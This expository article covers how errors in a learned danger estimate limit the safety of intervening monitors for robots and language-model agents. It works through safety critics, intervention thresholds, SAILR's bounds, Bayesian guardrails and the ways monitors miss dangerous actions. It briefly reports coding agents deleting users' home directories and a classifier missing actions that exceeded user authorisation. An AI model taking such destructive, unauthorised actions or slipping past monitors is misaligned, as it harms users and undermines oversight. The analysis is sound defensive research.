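# How errors in a monitor's own danger estimates limit the safety it can provide

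## What an intervening monitor is and how its estimate decides when it acts

An intervening monitor watches an agent and can block or replace its actions before they take effect. The agent might be a robot arm, a car, or a language model that runs commands on someone's computer. Each time the agent proposes an action, the monitor computes a danger estimate, which is a learned prediction of how likely or how severe harm would be if the action went ahead. The action proceeds unless the estimate is too high, in which case a backup policy takes over. The backup policy might be a cautious controller, a refusal, or a handoff to a human.

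Control engineers call this arrangement a safety filter. Hsu, Hu and Fisac (2023), in *The Safety Filter*, split it into a monitor, a fallback policy (the backup) and an intervention scheme that swaps or modifies the action. *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions* (2026) still uses the same parts. In theory, there is a perfect filter that overrides only those actions that would take the system out of the largest set of states from which it can stay safe indefinitely, so designers could build the agent without considering safety. But the computation needed to find this filter numerically grows exponentially with the number of variables that describe the system, and Hsu and colleagues put the practical limit at about six. A walking robot has far more. A coding agent's situation includes a file system and its user's intentions, and nobody has equations for how those change. Builders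 therefore train a model to predict danger from data and accept that it will make errors.

### The danger estimate

This section uses terms from reinforcement learning, the study of agents that learn by trial and error. A state $s$ is everything relevant about the situation at one moment. An action $a$ is what the agent does next, and a policy $\pi$ is a rule for choosing actions in each state. In the simplest case, the cost $c$ is 1 in states that count as violations (harmful outcomes the monitor is meant to prevent) and 0 in all others.

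A useful monitor has to predict, because it must act while the state is still recoverable, and checking the cost of the present state is not enough for that. *Q-learning-based Model-free Safety Filter* (Sue, Choudhary and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a car travelling at 80 km/h one metre from the curb. The car has not hit anything yet, but braking can no longer stop it in time.

The standard prediction is the cost Q-function. Thananjeyan, Balakrishna and colleagues (2020), in *Recovery RL*, a method for robots that learn new tasks, define it as the expected discounted sum of future costs when the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$ and policy $\pi$ chooses every action after that:

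$$Q^{\pi}(s,a)=\mathbb{E}\left[c_t+\gamma c_{t+1}+\gamma^2 c_{t+2}+\dots\right]$$

The discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1 and gives less weight to later harm. If $\gamma=1$ and the episode ends at the first violation, $Q$ is the probability that a violation ever happens.

A safety critic is a learned approximation of this function, written $\hat Q$. In *Learning to be Safe*, Srinivasan, Eysenbach and colleagues (2020) trained a critic one step at a time. The target for $\hat Q$ is 1 in a violating state and, in any other state, $\gamma$ times the critic's own estimate for the next state and action. Repeated over many transitions, this training carries the failure signal back to the steps that led to the failure, even though people labelled only the failure.

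Discounting lowers $Q$ for distant violations, so a monitor can let a dangerous action through even when its estimate is exact. Suppose a violation is certain and $\gamma=0.9$. The exact value of $Q$ is $0.9^{11}\approx 0.31$ eleven steps before the violation and about 0.28 twelve steps before it. A monitor with a threshold of 0.3 would therefore allow the action at twelve steps. Whoever sets the threshold has to know the discount factor and should not read $\hat Q=0.28$ as a 28% chance of harm.

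### Absolute and relative rules

The basic rule compares the estimate with a fixed threshold $\varepsilon$:

$$\text{executed action}=\begin{cases}a & \text{if } \hat Q(s,a)\le\varepsilon\\ \text{the backup policy's action} & \text{if } \hat Q(s,a)>\varepsilon\end{cases}$$

Recovery RL works this way. A task policy, trained only for the task, proposes an action, and the critic scores it. If the score $\hat Q$ is above the threshold, a recovery policy acts instead. Thananjeyan and colleagues train the recovery policy to make $\hat Q$ as small as possible. The same estimate therefore determines both when the recovery policy acts and what it does, so an error in $\hat Q$ can do damage in both ways.

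Sue and colleagues use the same rule with the sign reversed. High values mean safety, so the monitor steps in when the value falls to the threshold or below. The right threshold is 0 in their theory, but the learned function does not match the true one in practice, so they raise the threshold until the monitor is cautious enough.

Wagener, Boots and Cheng (2021), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Advantage-Based Intervention*, object to absolute rules. Their complaint concerns states where the backup policy is useless. If every available action is about equally dangerous, an absolute rule keeps intervening and gains nothing by it. They compare the proposed action with the backup policy $\mu$ instead, and intervene only if

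$$\hat Q(s,a)-\hat Q(s,\mu)>\eta$$

where $\hat Q(s,\mu)$ is the estimated danger of letting the backup choose the action and $\eta$ is the extra danger that the designer will tolerate. Some invented numbers show where the rules part ways, with $\varepsilon=0.25$ and $\eta=0.10$:

| Situation | Estimate for the proposed action | Estimate for the backup | Absolute rule | Relative rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
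| Arm swings towards a glass, can still pull back | 0.30 | 0.02 | intervene | intervene |
| Car already skids into the curb | 0.92 | 0.90 | intervene | pass |
| Arm drifts slowly towards the glass | 0.20 | 0.01 | pass | intervene |

With an exact estimate and $\eta=0$, Wagener and colleagues show that the monitored agent is at least as safe as the backup policy would be from the same starting point. This guarantee is strong if the backup is safe from that point and weak otherwise. The relative rule also needs two predictions, while the absolute rule needs one. If the monitor overestimates the danger of the backup, the gap between the two predictions shrinks, and the monitor does not intervene in some situations where it could have helped.

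### The same structure in language-model systems

In a language-model system, the state is the conversation or run so far, and the action is a reply or a tool call (a command the model sends to another program). Several kinds of model can produce the danger estimate.

Guard models are language models that developers train to classify prompts, responses or actions as safe or unsafe. For agents, *Safe Actions Alone Do Not Ensure Safe Agents* (2026) writes the guard as a function $r_t=G(x,\tau_t)$ of the task $x$ and the run so far $\tau_t$, and notes that current guards mostly look for forbidden actions. A guard's output usually depends on a threshold, though it often looks like a plain verdict. *RePolicy* (2026), which compares several guards, counts one guard's output as unsafe when the probability of the word "Yes" reaches 0.5, and counts another guard's middle label, "Controversial", as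 unsafe too. Both are choices about when to intervene. *BanglaVeilGuard* (2026), a guard for prompts in Bangla, refuses a prompt if its unsafe score is at least 0.43, otherwise sends it for review if the classifier's uncertainty is at least 0.45, and otherwise allows it. A second setting lowers the refusal threshold to 0.35 to catch more unsafe prompts.

Cost models came from chatbot training. In Safe RLHF, as *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) summarises it, a reward model scores how helpful an answer is, a separate cost model scores how harmful it is, and training maximises reward while keeping the average cost below a limit. Limiting the average doesn't stop any particular answer, so this alone is not an intervening monitor. A cost model comes close to being one when its score steers the text during generation. *On Almost Surely Safe Alignment of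 Large Language Models at Inference-Time* (2025) describes a critic of about 0.7 billion parameters that estimates the eventual cost of a half-written response. This is about the closest that language models come to a cost Q-function.

The remaining kind of monitor predicts how a partly finished agent run will end. *PrefixGuard* (2026) learns its warnings from records labelled only with the run's final success or failure. *DreamGuard* (Lin, Yu and colleagues, 2026) starts from a case where each action looks harmless on its own: an agent finds an internal file, moves it into a workspace folder, and later creates a public link to the folder. The monitor computes one score for immediate hazard and another for risk that builds up over the run. It blocks the action if the hazard score crosses one threshold, and holds it if a combined score crosses another. The training label for the build-up score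 is 1 at the hazardous step and decays exponentially over the steps before it, much like a discount factor.

These estimates can rest on different assumptions about what happens next. Wagener and colleagues' ideal critic estimates the danger if the backup policy takes over after the proposed action. Recovery RL's critic estimates the danger if the agent carries on with the monitor still in place. The kind of failure predictor that *Calibration Is Not Control* (2026) examines estimates the danger if the agent simply continues. Moving the internal file is nearly harmless under the first assumption and quite dangerous under the last, so a threshold tuned for one of these scores is of little use for another.

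### One deletion, four outcomes

Coding agents sometimes delete the wrong files. The programmer Simon Willison (2025) quoted a clean-up command from Anthropic's Claude Code, `rm -rf tests/ patches/ plan/ ~/`, whose last two characters stand for the user's home directory. The following summer, Willison (2026) quoted OpenAI's Thibault Sottiaux on reports that GPT-5.6 had mistakenly deleted the home directory while trying to set up a temporary one. This happened mostly when users had turned off both the sandbox (which confines what the agent can touch) and automatic review.

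In this example, a monitor with a threshold of 0.10 reviews such an agent's actions before they run. The user has asked the agent to clear out old files, and the agent proposes to delete a directory. The estimates are again invented.

| Directory | Contents | Danger estimate | Monitor | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `build/` | compiler output that one command recreates | 0.01 | passes | correct pass |
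| `plan/` | a week of notes with no other copy | 0.04 | passes | miss |
| `data/` | a copy of files that a server also holds | 0.35 | blocks | false alarm |
| `~/` | the whole home directory | 0.97 | blocks | correct intervention |

A miss is a dangerous action that the monitor lets through, and a false alarm is an intervention against an action that would have been safe. The difference between `build/` and `plan/` is whether the contents exist anywhere else, and the command doesn't include that information.

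The sorting is harder than the table makes it look, because danger is a probability. A deletion with a 30% chance of destroying the only copy is dangerous even if a spare copy later turns up. Anyone who counts only the disasters will record that deletion as a correct pass, so testers usually label the actions as well as the results.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports such figures for a real monitor, a classifier that checks Claude Code's riskier commands before they run. The classifier missed 17% of 52 real actions in which the agent had exceeded what the user authorised (about nine misses, so the rate is rough), and it blocked 0.4% of harmless actions in a sample of 10,000 tool calls. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier correctly identified the danger but wrongly treated the action as authorised. For instance, it accepted a request to clean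 up a pull request as consent to overwrite the project's history.

When the monitor refuses an action, this system's backup policy is to give the agent a reason and an instruction to find a safer route. After three refusals in a row or twenty in a session, a human decides instead. A false alarm therefore usually causes only one retry. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a later test in which the classifier blocked 89% of planted dangerous commands, while 1,053 paid testers clicking through approval prompts caught 13.6%. The planted commands were clearly dangerous, so 89% probably overstates the monitor's performance on cases like `plan/`.

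### Miscalibration, optimism and coverage gaps

An estimate can be wrong in three ways that matter for what follows.

Miscalibration is a mismatch between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. When a calibrated monitor gives actions a 10% chance of causing harm, about 10% of them do. A monitor can separate safe from unsafe actions well and still be miscalibrated. In *Safety Reconstructed* (2026), the guard models LLaDA-Guard and WildGuard have nearly the same F1, a measure that combines misses and false alarms (84.91 against 84.83), but WildGuard's probabilities are clearly less reliable. Miscalibration may do no harm at one fixed, well-tested threshold. It matters when somebody moves the threshold or reads a score of 0.1 as a 10% chance of harm.

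Optimism is an error that makes danger look smaller than it is, either by underestimating a cost or by overestimating a reward. Since the monitor acts only when its danger estimate is high, optimism produces misses, and training can cause it. Pessimism, the opposite error, produces false alarms. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) shows an earlier cost model giving scores of 0.80 and 0.70, both on the unsafe side, to answers labeled "safe". This happened partly because the cost model learned from comparisons, which forced it to rate one of two harmless answers as more harmful. Srinivasan and colleagues warn that pessimism can also arise when the training data include a reckless early policy, since a cautious action can look dangerous because of what that policy did next.

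A coverage gap is a set of situations where the monitor has too little data or information for its estimate to be meaningful. Lin and colleagues trained DreamGuard and set its thresholds on one benchmark, where it raised false alarms on 3.7% of the safe runs they had held back for testing. With the same thresholds on AgentDojo, a different set of tool-use tasks, its false-alarm rate was 29.4%. More varied data might close that gap, but data cannot help when the input lacks the decisive fact, as with the notes in `plan/`. Anthropic dealt with one such case by changing the input. Before a command that could discard uncommitted work, the classifier now receives the repository's status, which lists the changes that would be lost.

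The errors can cancel out in the overall average. If a monitor rates 1,000 actions as 10% dangerous and 100 of them cause harm, it is perfectly calibrated overall. But if 100 of those actions were deletions and 50 of the deletions caused harm, the monitor greatly underestimated the danger of deletions and somewhat overestimated the danger of everything else.

Guarantees for intervening monitors tend to depend on the estimate being accurate. Thananjeyan and colleagues say that their scheme protects the agent if $\hat Q$ is correct and the recovery policy lowers it. *Human-AI Safety* (2024), which extends the safety filter to conversational systems, proves its result for any backup policy, as long as the monitor accurately predicts whether that backup will succeed. Learned monitors do not meet this condition exactly. They act on $\hat Q$, but the harm depends on the true danger $Q$, so anyone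 who builds or judges such a system needs to know how much the difference reduces safety.

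## How accurate the estimate must be for a given level of safety

Wagener and colleagues worked out how much safety a monitor loses when its estimate is wrong. Their method, SAILR (Safe Advantage-based Intervention for Learning policies with Reinforcement), uses the relative rule, in which $\eta$ is the extra danger the monitor tolerates. Their main safety result is an upper bound on the danger of the monitored agent. The bound holds for any agent, including a reckless one, because its conditions concern only the monitor and the backup.

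Danger here means the discounted probability of a violation. The agent receives a penalty of 1 when it enters a violation, and it cannot recover or fail again, so its total discounted penalty lies between 0 and 1. This total equals the chance of a violation in a run that stops after each step with probability $1-\gamma$. The average length of such a run, $1/(1-\gamma)$, is called the horizon, and is 100 steps when $\gamma=0.99$. The horizon multiplies the monitor's errors.

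### A condition on the estimate

An exact critic is consistent from one step to the next. If an action has a danger of 0.2, then the danger one step later, averaged over everything that might happen, is also 0.2 (apart from discounting). Learned critics break this consistency, and Wagener and colleagues measure by how much. They call an intervention rule $\sigma$-admissible if, in every safe state $s$ and for every action $a$,

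$$\hat Q(s,a)+\sigma\ \ge\ c(s,a)+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}\left[\hat Q(s',\mu)\right]$$

where $s'$ is the next state and $\mu$ is the backup policy. (The estimate must also lie between 0 and $\gamma$ in safe states.) The left side is the danger estimated now plus an allowance $\sigma$. The right side is the present cost plus the average estimate one step later, with the backup in charge. So $\sigma$ has to cover the largest upward revision that the monitor will make, on average, after any action. If a monitor rates an arm movement at 0.02 and then, on average, rates the resulting situation at 0.05, $\sigma$ is at least about 0.03.

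If the condition holds, the true danger of taking an action and then handing over to the backup is at most $\hat Q(s,a)+\sigma/(1-\gamma)$, so with $\sigma=0$ the estimate is never too low. But a critic that overestimates the danger everywhere can still need a large $\sigma$, if its estimate is slightly too high now and much too high one step later.

### The bound

The proof rests on the performance difference lemma, a standard identity in reinforcement learning. In words, the gap between the danger estimated at the start and the danger that the agent really runs is the sum of all the revisions along the way. Write $\hat V(s)$ for $\hat Q(s,\mu)$, the estimated danger of letting the backup act, and $\pi'$ for the agent with its monitor. Then

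$$V^{\pi'}(s_0)-\hat V(s_0)=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t\ge 0}\gamma^t\big(c_t+\gamma\hat V(s_{t+1})-\hat V(s_t)\big)\Big]$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ averages over the runs of the monitored agent, and $c_t$ and $s_t$ are the cost and the state at step $t$. The weights $\gamma^t$ add up to $1/(1-\gamma)$, which is how the horizon enters. The identity holds because almost everything in the sum cancels. Each estimate appears once with a plus sign, as the value of the next state, and once with a minus sign, as the value of the current one. Only the costs and the very first estimate remain.

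For an action $a$ in state $s$, averaging over the next state $s'$ and then adding and subtracting $\hat Q(s,a)$ splits the inner bracket in two:

$$\Big(c(s,a)+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}[\hat V(s')]-\hat Q(s,a)\Big)+\Big(\hat Q(s,a)-\hat V(s)\Big)$$

Admissibility keeps the first part at or below $\sigma$. The second part is the estimated excess danger over the backup. It is at most $\eta$ on average, because the monitor replaces every action with a larger excess by the backup's own choice, whose excess averages zero. The result is

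$$V^{\pi'}(s_0)\ \le\ \hat Q(s_0,\mu)+\frac{\sigma+\eta}{1-\gamma}$$

The monitored agent's danger is about equal to the backup's estimated danger at the start, plus the horizon times the sum of the slack and the threshold.

Wagener and colleagues show that if $\hat Q$ never differs from an exact critic by more than $\delta$, the error adds at most $(1+\gamma)\delta$ to $\sigma$. This is because the current estimate may be $\delta$ too low while the next one is $\delta$ too high, and the discount applies only to the second. The table shows the resulting accuracy requirement for $\eta=0$ and a backup with an estimated danger of 0.

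| $\gamma$ | Horizon | Bound on added danger if $\delta=0.01$ | Sharper bound, same $\delta$ | Largest $\delta$ that keeps added danger under 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 steps | 0.19 | 0.16 | 0.0026 |
| 0.99 | 100 steps | 1.99 | 0.67 | 0.00025 |
| 0.999 | 1,000 steps | 19.99 | 0.95 | 0.000025 |

An error of one percentage point would be excellent for most learned predictors, but at $\gamma=0.99$ it gives a bound of 1.99 on the added danger, which guarantees nothing because danger can't exceed 1. Keeping the added danger under 0.05 requires an error below about 0.00025 in every state and for every action. Even checking that accuracy would be hard. To measure a 1% danger with a standard error of 0.00025, a tester would need about 160,000 trials of a single situation.

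The sharper bound comes from the same proof. An agent that has already failed cannot fail again, so danger only accumulates while the run is still safe. This gives

$$V^{\pi'}(s_0)\ \le\ \frac{(1-\gamma)\,\hat Q(s_0,\mu)+\sigma+\eta}{1-\gamma+\sigma+\eta}$$

which never exceeds 1. (One line of the printed proof has $V$ where it needs $1-V$, but the formula is right.) It rescues the case of $\delta=0.01$ from being meaningless, though few people would accept a monitor with a guarantee of 0.67. For small errors the two bounds nearly agree.

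### How small errors accumulate

An excess danger of 0.001 per step, if the monitor never detects it, adds up to $0.001/(1-0.99)=0.1$. For example, a robot might be rolling slowly towards a staircase, with braking as its backup policy. Braking always works at the start, but each step forward makes it slightly less reliable. The monitor's estimate of the danger of rolling on is 0.001 too low, so rolling on looks exactly as safe as braking, and the monitor allows it. At the next step, the monitor compares rolling on with braking from the new position, which is slightly more dangerous than braking one step earlier, and again finds no difference.

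With $\gamma=0.99$, the danger of braking grows to 0.17 after 100 steps, and the robot falls after about 239. None of the monitor's estimates was ever off by more than 0.001. Discounted back to the start, the fall counts as $0.99^{239}\approx 0.09$, which is also what the sharper bound gives for $\sigma=0.001$. So the bound isn't loose in this case. (The figure is so low only because of discounting: if this robot runs for long enough, it always falls.)

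An absolute rule with a threshold of 0.25 would have stopped this robot around step 125, because the estimate keeps rising even though the difference stays at zero. That is rather late, since braking from there already carries a danger of 0.25. Even so, an absolute check seems worth running alongside a relative one.

Absolute rules can also let danger accumulate over a series of actions that each fall within the threshold. If the critic's estimate assumes that the backup takes over after the proposed action, a threshold of 0.01 allows one action with a 1% chance of immediate harm after another. A hundred such actions have a 63% chance of causing harm, even if every estimate is exact. If the estimate instead assumes that the agent will carry on, as in Recovery RL, it includes the later steps and would exceed the threshold sooner.

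The same arithmetic affects how developers should report results for language-model agents. *G-CARB* (2026), on tool-using agents, judges harm over the whole run rather than as a rate per executed action. If an agent reads a private file at step 3 and sends its contents out at step 200, the per-action rate is one in 200, or 0.5%. Another 200 harmless steps would halve that rate, even though the data would still have leaked.

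The horizon also appears in bounds on lost reward. In *Guarded Policy Optimization with Imperfect Online Demonstrations* (Xue, Peng and colleagues, 2023), a teacher policy guards a student that is still learning. The teacher takes over when the student's choice would lower the expected return by more than a threshold. The pair's expected return is then at most threshold$/(1-\gamma)$ below the teacher's own, and the bound is somewhat tighter if the teacher intervenes often. Under a simpler rule, where the teacher intervenes when the student picks an action the teacher would rarely choose, the bound grows with $1/(1-\gamma)^2$. At $\gamma=0.99$ the factor is 10,000 instead of 100. In theory, then, predicting consequences is much better than checking whether the agent behaves like a trusted policy, but this comparison assumes that the predictions are exact.

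### Errors that cost safety, errors that cost performance, and errors that cancel

The admissibility condition shows that underestimating danger reduces safety. Overestimating it reduces performance, and Wagener and colleagues bound that loss too. SAILR trains the agent while the monitor is active and treats each intervention as the end of the run, with a penalty, so the agent learns to avoid interventions and can later run without the monitor. Its return is lower than any other policy's by at most $2P/(1-\gamma)$, plus any shortfall from imperfect training, where $P$ is the probability that the monitor would have overridden that other policy at some point in a run. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, so the largest possible return is $1/(1-\gamma)$, and the loss apart from the training shortfall is at most a fraction $2P$ of it.

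False alarms also accumulate. If the monitor would wrongly override a good policy on 0.1% of its steps, $P$ is about 0.09 at $\gamma=0.99$, and the agent may lose up to 18% of the maximum return. An overly cautious backup causes a similar loss if the rule for intervening is wrong. Xue and colleagues describe a car behind a slow vehicle. If the teacher always prefers to follow, and intervenes whenever the student does something else, the car never overtakes.

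A constant error does no harm under the relative rule. Suppose a critic's estimates are 0.05 too low everywhere (ignoring any that would fall below 0). The relative rule subtracts one estimate from another, so the offset cancels and every decision is the same as with an exact critic. The uniform bound on added danger would still be 9.95, because it uses only the size of the error. Under an absolute rule, the same offset acts like a higher threshold. With $\varepsilon=0.25$, an arm movement with a true danger of 0.30 would be estimated at 0.25 and pass. The relative rule is affected by errors that differ between the proposed action and the backup, or between one step and the next. A builder who knows only a critic's average error can't tell whether the error is constant or varies in these ways.

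Errors also do no harm when they are too small to change a decision. If each estimate is off by at most 0.01, the difference between two of them is off by at most 0.02. Suppose every action is either no more dangerous than the backup or more than 0.04 more dangerous. A threshold of $\eta=0.02$ then sorts all actions correctly, and the monitored agent is as safe as the backup, even though the worst-case bound is useless. The robot at the staircase had no such gap, since each of its steps was only slightly more dangerous than braking.

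Two recent papers use conditions of this kind. *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) derives a bound on lost performance that grows with the error in the estimated harm rate and with the horizon. It then derives a tighter bound on excess harm by assuming a margin condition, under which near-ties between actions are rare. In *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026), the agent picks the action with the highest utility minus $\lambda$ times an overseer's penalty. If the penalty separates every harmful action from a safe baseline by at least $\kappa$, and no action beats the baseline by more than $B$ in utility, then $\lambda\ge B/\kappa$ prevents all harm. Halving the margin $\kappa$ doubles the $\lambda$ required, so a larger $\lambda$ can make up for a weak overseer unless the margin is zero. The deletion of `plan/` shows this limit, because its true danger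 was well above the threshold but the estimate was 0.04, an error as large as the margin.

### Errors on the states that the agent visits

The uniform bound depends on the monitor's largest error in any state. The performance difference lemma averages only over the steps the monitored agent visits, so the first part of the bracket can be large in some places without much effect. If the slack is 0.02 on 1% of the visited steps and zero on the rest, it averages 0.0002 and adds 0.02 to the danger. An error of 0.5 in a state the agent never reaches adds nothing. Keeping this average small is much easier than keeping every error within 0.00025, which is probably why monitors work at all.

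But the average must be over the states that the agent visits *with the monitor in place*. Ray (2026), in *What Can Be Enforced?*, points out that blocking an action changes what the agent proposes next. Scores from unmonitored runs therefore may not show the trade-off between misses and false blocks that the monitor will achieve in use, so Ray's experiments include paired reruns with the monitor in the loop.

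A bound in Xue and colleagues limits the difference between the two sets of states to the intervention rate times the horizon, times how differently the teacher and student act. At $\gamma=0.99$, the bound allows the states to be almost completely different with an intervention rate of only 1%, if the teacher and student choose very different actions. *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (2025) gives the matching result for costs. Estimating a new policy's cost on the old policy's states requires a worst-case correction that grows with $1/(1-\gamma)^2$. A small test error on old logs is therefore weak evidence that a monitor will be accurate if it intervenes often.

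### SAILR in practice

Wagener and colleagues tested SAILR on two simulated robots. The first is a point that earns reward for moving quickly around a circle but must stay in a strip narrower than the circle. Its backup policy brakes until the point stops. The danger estimate came either from neural networks trained on 10 million examples or from a model of the robot's motion that used the correct mass or half of it. The second robot is a half-cheetah, a two-legged runner that must keep one body part within a certain range of heights.

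On the point robot, all three versions of SAILR earned more reward and were safer in deployment than the comparison methods, and they had fewer violations during training. One of the comparison methods also filtered actions, using a conservative critic (trained to overestimate danger). On the half-cheetah, SAILR had orders of magnitude fewer training violations and earned reward comparable to that of a standard constrained method.

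The theorem's guarantee is too loose to explain these results. With $\gamma=0.99$, the experiments used thresholds of 0.08 for the neural networks and 0.2 for the half-cheetah's planner, which make the threshold term 8 and 20 respectively, before adding any estimation error. The monitors were far safer than guaranteed, presumably because the agents rarely used the full allowance under the threshold.

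Deliberate pessimism also helped. In the main experiments, the cost rose gradually as the robot approached the boundary instead of jumping from 0 to 1 there, so the estimate was high before any violation. When Wagener and colleagues used a plain 0-or-1 cost on the point robot, only the version with a correct model was still both safe during training and successful afterwards. When the model had the wrong mass, violations compounded during training, and the deployed agent earned less reward and was less safe. The same wrong model caused far fewer violations with the gradual cost. The outcome therefore depended heavily on how well the cost function tolerated the model's error, not only on the size of that error.

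Violation counts alone can be a misleading way to judge a monitor. In the half-cheetah experiments, a simple monitor that looked one step ahead had no violations in training, yet the agent it trained was consistently unsafe once the monitor was removed. Wagener and colleagues think the monitor rejected every available action in some states. The agent can't learn to avoid interventions there, and may accept the penalty in exchange for reward earned earlier.

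### Blocking actions that look dangerous under any plausible theory

The results so far concern how wrong a single estimate may be. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) instead starts from many theories of how the world works. Each theory implies its own probability of harm, and the monitor rejects an action if that probability is above a limit $C$ under any sufficiently plausible theory.

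In the earlier example of deleting `plan/`, suppose the evidence gives a 95% chance that a nightly job copies the directory and a 5% chance that no copy exists. The average danger is 0.05, so a monitor with a limit of 0.10 would allow the deletion. A cautious monitor would block it if 5% counts as plausible, because the danger is 1 under the theory that no copy exists.

The definition of plausible uses a number $\alpha$ between 0 and 1. Bayes' rule gives each theory a posterior probability, which combines its prior probability with how well it predicted the data. The monitor ranks the theories by posterior and keeps each one whose posterior is at least $\alpha$ times the combined posterior of itself and all theories ranked above it. Call the resulting set $\mathcal I^{\alpha}$. If $\tau^*$ is the true theory, $P(\tau^*)$ its prior probability and $\alpha<\beta\,P(\tau^*)$, then with probability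 at least $1-\beta$

$$P(\text{harm}\mid\tau^*)\ \le\ \max_{\tau\in\mathcal I^{\alpha}}P(\text{harm}\mid\tau)$$

for every action and at all times at once. The argument is short. True theories tend to predict the data well, so it is unlikely that bad luck ever makes one look very implausible: the chance that its posterior drops below $\beta$ times its prior, at any time, is at most $\beta$. Otherwise the true theory stays in the set, and the maximum over the set is at least as high as its own prediction. The data need not be independent, which matters because an agent's actions influence what it sees next. If the data *are* independent, a single cautious theory is eventually enough, but the result doesn't specify how much data that takes.

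This bound has no term for the critic's error. It requires the true theory to be among those considered, with a prior above zero. Bengio and colleagues show what can happen otherwise with the example of a fair coin. The monitor considers only two theories, one in which heads are more likely and one in which tails are more likely by the same amount. The posterior never settles, and comes arbitrarily close to certainty in one theory, then in the other, infinitely often. A monitor in this situation would often be very confident in one theory even though both are equally wrong. Conformal calibration needs no list of theories, but its guarantee holds only on average over cases.

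The experiment used a slot machine with ten arms. If it pays out more than a certain amount, it explodes and the episode ends. The average payout of each arm depends on a hidden string of ten bits, and all 1,024 possible strings are equally likely at first. The agent prefers arms that seem to pay well, which are also the most likely to cause an explosion. Bengio and colleagues ran 10,000 episodes of up to 25 steps for each setting.

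When $\alpha$ was close to 0, the monitor rejected almost every action, and the agent rarely died but earned little. When $\alpha$ was close to 1, the monitor rejected few actions and the agent died often. At values in between, it did about as well as a simpler monitor that averages over all theories, sometimes slightly better or worse. This result is disappointing for the cautious rule, and the small $\alpha$ needed for a guarantee may explain it. For a 95% guarantee, $\alpha$ must be below $0.05/1024$, or about 1 in 20,000. At that level a theory stays in the set until the data have almost completely ruled it out, and with 1,024 theories, usually at least one of them still in the set predicts an explosion.

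For large $\alpha$, the bound held much more often than the theory guaranteed, but the overestimates of danger came from the safer arms. Among arms with a true harm probability of 0.5, the monitor usually underestimated the danger. A monitor can therefore overestimate danger in most cases and still underestimate it in the cases that matter.

One comparison monitor used the true harm probabilities, but with $C=0.1$ its agent still died often because risk accumulates across actions. An agent that takes 25 actions with a 10% risk each has a 93% chance of dying. To keep the total risk over 25 actions below 5%, $C$ would have to be about 0.002.

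### Later guardrails of this kind

The Bayesian rule is now part of a larger proposal called Scientist AI, a system that would predict without pursuing goals. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) suggests using this system as a guardrail that blocks an action if the estimated probability of harm is too high, or if harm is plausible under any reasonable interpretation of the safety goals. The second condition adds uncertainty about what the rules mean to uncertainty about the world. The guardrail can also reject questions whose premise is nearly impossible, since probabilities conditional on such a premise are unreliable.

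Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, replace the absolute limit with a relative one. Their guardrail withholds an answer if releasing it would raise the log-odds of harm, $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, by too much compared with staying silent. On this scale a rise from 0.1% to 1% counts as much as a rise from 50% to 91%, so the rule is strict about even small absolute increases in the probability of a rare disaster. The rule relies on silence being the safe choice, and they note that cases where it isn't need separate analysis.

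They also address the approximation error that the 2024 paper left open. If the computed probability is within $\delta$ of the exact posterior, a builder can keep decisions valid by tightening the limit by $\delta$. For a single decision, this is a minor restriction. But they warn that the risks from many individually acceptable releases can add up to an unacceptable total, and suggest splitting a fixed risk budget among the releases, which makes each release's limit depend on the horizon again. Their main theorem concerns a different danger, that training might produce a predictor whose underestimates of harm combine into a harmful plan. The theorem does not cover ordinary errors caused by missing data, and neither of the two quantities in its bound can be computed in practice.

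In *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, Ebtekar and Cohen (2026) give a theoretical answer to over-caution. Their agent considers a very large loss possible, although its real rewards always lie between 0 and 1. After a long run of good rewards, this makes it wary of untested strategies. A safe mentor takes over whenever the agent's predicted value falls below a threshold. The agent also lets mentors explore on its behalf, less and less often, and Ebtekar and Cohen prove that its average reward eventually catches up with that of its best mentor. Unlike at the slot machine with a small $\alpha$, caution therefore doesn't hold the agent back forever. Their safety result is that the agent is never the first to trigger an event of any sufficiently simple kind. Once a mentor has triggered such an event, even by accident, the result no longer covers events of that kind.

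## Why training makes danger estimates too optimistic

The bounds so far allow the monitor to err in either direction, but common ways of training a safety critic make it underestimate danger. This can happen even if each error is random noise with an average of zero.

### How taking a minimum turns noise into optimism

Suppose a robot can choose between five movements, each with a true danger of 0.2. The critic has learned from limited data, so each of its five estimates contains independent, normally distributed noise with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.1. Every estimate is right on average. But a robot that picks the movement with the lowest estimate also tends to pick the most negative error. The lowest of five such errors averages 1.16 standard deviations below zero, so

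$$\mathbb{E}\left[\min_a \hat Q(s,a)\right]\approx 0.2-1.16\times 0.1\approx 0.08$$

The chosen movement still has a danger of 0.2.

This effect is called minimisation bias, and it doesn't depend on the normal distribution. The lowest estimate can never be higher than the estimate for the safest action, which is right on average, so the expected minimum is at or below the true minimum. The gap grows with the noise and with the number of similar actions. With ten movements, the expected minimum is about 0.05. With five movements and noise of 0.2, it is −0.03, which is lower than any danger can be. The bias nearly disappears if one action is clearly the safest. For example, with two movements whose true dangers are 0.2 and 0.5, noise of 0.1 lowers the expected minimum by less than 0.001.

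Sebastian Thrun and Anton Schwartz described the same bias for rewards in 1993. An agent that seeks reward takes the maximum of its estimates, so noise makes its prospects look too good. Hado van Hasselt's double Q-learning (2010) learns two separate estimates and uses one to pick the action and the other to score it. If their errors are independent, choosing with the first doesn't select for optimistic errors in the second, and the average score in the example returns to 0.2. Gao, Ding and colleagues apply the argument to costs in *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration* (2025). They note that separate estimates help less in actor-critic methods, where one network chooses actions and another scores them, because the policy changes slowly and the two estimates stay similar.

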